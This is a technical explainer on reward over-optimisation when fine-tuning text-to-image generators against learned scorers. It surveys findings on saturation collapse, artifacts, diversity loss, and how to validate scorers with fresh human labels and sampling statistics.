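Optimising a generator too strongly for a score can also make its images worse. The score keeps rising while human ratings or diversity fall, a problem researchers call reward over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Ordinary scoring errors aren't enough to make image quality fall under stronger optimisation. Suppose true quality $q$ and the score $s$ follow a joint normal distribution. At the KL-regularised optimum, average quality changes by $\text{Cov}(q, s)/\beta$, which is positive for any scorer that is even slightly informative. Stronger optimisation (smaller $\beta$) therefore always helps in this simple model, although part of the rise in score doesn't reflect better images. Quality falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes as the generator's output shifts. For example, if more saturated colours improved most of the pictures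 a scorer learned from, the scorer may keep adding points for saturation far beyond the level at which people would object.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports that when a generator was trained on HPSv2, the score kept rising, but the images became severely over-saturated and their quality collapsed at around step 160. The explanation is that GRPO scales rewards within each group, so four images with scores of 0.300, 0.301, 0.302 and 0.303 get the same training signals as four with scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. When scores are nearly equal, this scaling turns meaningless differences into strong updates. The paper proposes comparing the images in pairs and using each image's win rate as its reward, which made training more stable.

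Other scorers can reveal part of the damage. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator only on CLIP's score and tracked three other scores. ICT, like CLIP, measures how well text and image match, while HPS and HP predict human preference.

| Change from the original model | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
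| CLIP, the training reward | +0.03% | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | 0.00% | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | 0.00% | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | 0.00% | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Stopping at step 200 would have kept almost half of the CLIP gain at almost no cost to the preference scores.

Ba and colleagues argue that over-optimisation arises because training uses one global target for all prompts, although some prompts allow much higher scores than others. The loss they criticise is a constant minus the reward, and the constant can't bias the updates by itself because it doesn't affect the gradient. Their more convincing point is that nothing in the loss indicates when a prompt's score has reached its realistic maximum.

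Their remedy gives each prompt its own target: a set of images that no other image equals or beats on every score. It then moves weaker images towards that set. A vision-language model also checks for signs of collapse and removes the reward responsible. Ba and colleagues report that people preferred the results in nearly 80% of comparisons. Yet only 17.1% of the images improved on all four scores, so average scores can rise even when many images get worse on at least one.

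Several scorers can also miss the same fault. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro on different rewards and found duplicated limbs, distorted objects and merged bodies under all of them. They then tested scorers on 202 image pairs in which people had marked one image as faulty and the other as free of such faults. In the table, a tie counts as half right.

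| Scorer | Accuracy at picking the faultless image |
|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | 42% |
| DeQA | 51% |
| HPS | 53% |
| UnifiedReward | 65% |
| ImageReward | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 80% |

DeQA's near-chance result means that the DeQA gains in Chen and colleagues' experiments say little about malformed objects.

As a remedy, Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, a general vision-language model whose instruction they tuned on about 200 example images. Adding it to HPS training raised a benchmark's realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetics score from 0.61 to 0.55. ArtifactReward needs few examples because it targets one fault that people have already recognised.

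Diversity can fall even when each picture looks good. *ImageReFL* (Sorokin, Nakhodnov and colleagues, 2025) measured diversity as the average cosine distance between the DINO features of pictures generated from one prompt. This distance shrank as training raised the HPSv2.1 score, and the generator produced similar faces and repeated patches of light in the background. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this preference mode collapse and counters it by correcting the reward for the scorer's biases.

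Sorokin and colleagues instead use the trained model for only some of the generation steps. They run the original model for the first 10 of 40 steps, to preserve its variety of composition and pose, and the trained model for the other 30. This restored much of the variety. Their full method trains the generator to improve partly noised real photographs, and then uses the trained model for only the last 10 steps. The approach protects variety in composition, but the final steps can still give every picture the same texture or colours.

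Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* that even early fine-tuning on human feedback could improve the match to the prompt while reducing fidelity or diversity. *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) proposed trusting a reward less where the scorer is unsure. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) linked the problem to primacy bias, a network's tendency to overfit to what it learns early in training.

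Most of these cases rely on other scorers or on the researchers' own inspection of the pictures. The clearest human evidence is Mao and colleagues' comparison of PickScore and DINO rewards, but it covers only finished models. Measuring the change directly would require people to rate pictures from several points in one training run.

### Checks with fresh human labels

Developers often check a generator with a second scorer because it costs almost nothing. This check fails when the second scorer is related to the one that supplied the labels or rewards. Suppose each scorer agrees with people on 80% of pairs. The two will agree with each other on 68% of pairs if their errors are independent and on 100% if their errors are identical. High agreement can therefore be a sign of shared errors.

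Training makes this worse. Suppose the training scorer gives orange-tinted pictures a bonus of 0.2, and a related scorer used for grading gives them 0.15. If training raises the share of tinted pictures from 30% to 76%, the average grade rises by 0.07 even though the pictures are no better. Semi-DPO's evaluation carries the same risk because its labellers and graders overlap. Using a grader with a different architecture reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since HPSv3 and PickScore start from different kinds of model and both score attractive faces higher.

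A sample of new human judgements does reveal where a scorer and people differ. If a scorer agrees with people on a share $a$ of $n$ randomly chosen pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{a(1 - a)}{n}}$$

At 80% agreement, 250 labels give a margin of 5 percentage points. A margin of 2.5 points takes about 1,000.

That sample measures only the overall rate, which can look fine even when the scorer does badly on a subgroup. Suppose night scenes make up 5% of the pool, and the scorer is right on 82% of day scenes and 42% of night scenes. Overall agreement is still 80%. A random sample of 250 contains about 12 night scenes, too few to estimate their rate with a margin of error below 20 points. Each subgroup therefore needs its own 250 labels. Collecting 250 night scenes by random sampling would take about 5,000 labels, so sampling them separately requires far fewer.

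Testing a scorer on many subgroups produces false alarms. When Xu compared the LAION predictor's behaviour across seven population groups, the largest difference between two groups looked significant on its own, but a test of all seven together found no reliable difference. If a scorer appears to do badly on one subgroup out of twenty, the developer should label a second sample from that subgroup before acting on the result.

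The labelled pictures also have to come from the current generator. A sample collected before training contains few of the over-saturated or malformed pictures that training may produce later, so the scorer can pass the first check and fail on the new output. People should repeat the check after each substantial round of training.

Checking a scorer against human labels can miss a bias that the raters share. If raters favour attractive faces, a scorer that does the same will agree with them, and its bias will be counted as accuracy. According to Mannering and colleagues' results, asking about a specific quality, such as fidelity, reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

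For a known attribute, a developer can instead count how often it appears before and after training. With 100 pictures from each model, a rise in orange tints from 30% to 76% would be obvious, because the margins of error are about 9 and 8 percentage points. The scorer's original bonus of 0.2 would be harder to detect. People would have to choose between tinted and untinted pictures of equal quality. If they chose the tinted one 50% of the time and the scorer favoured it 55% of the time, it would take almost 800 human choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
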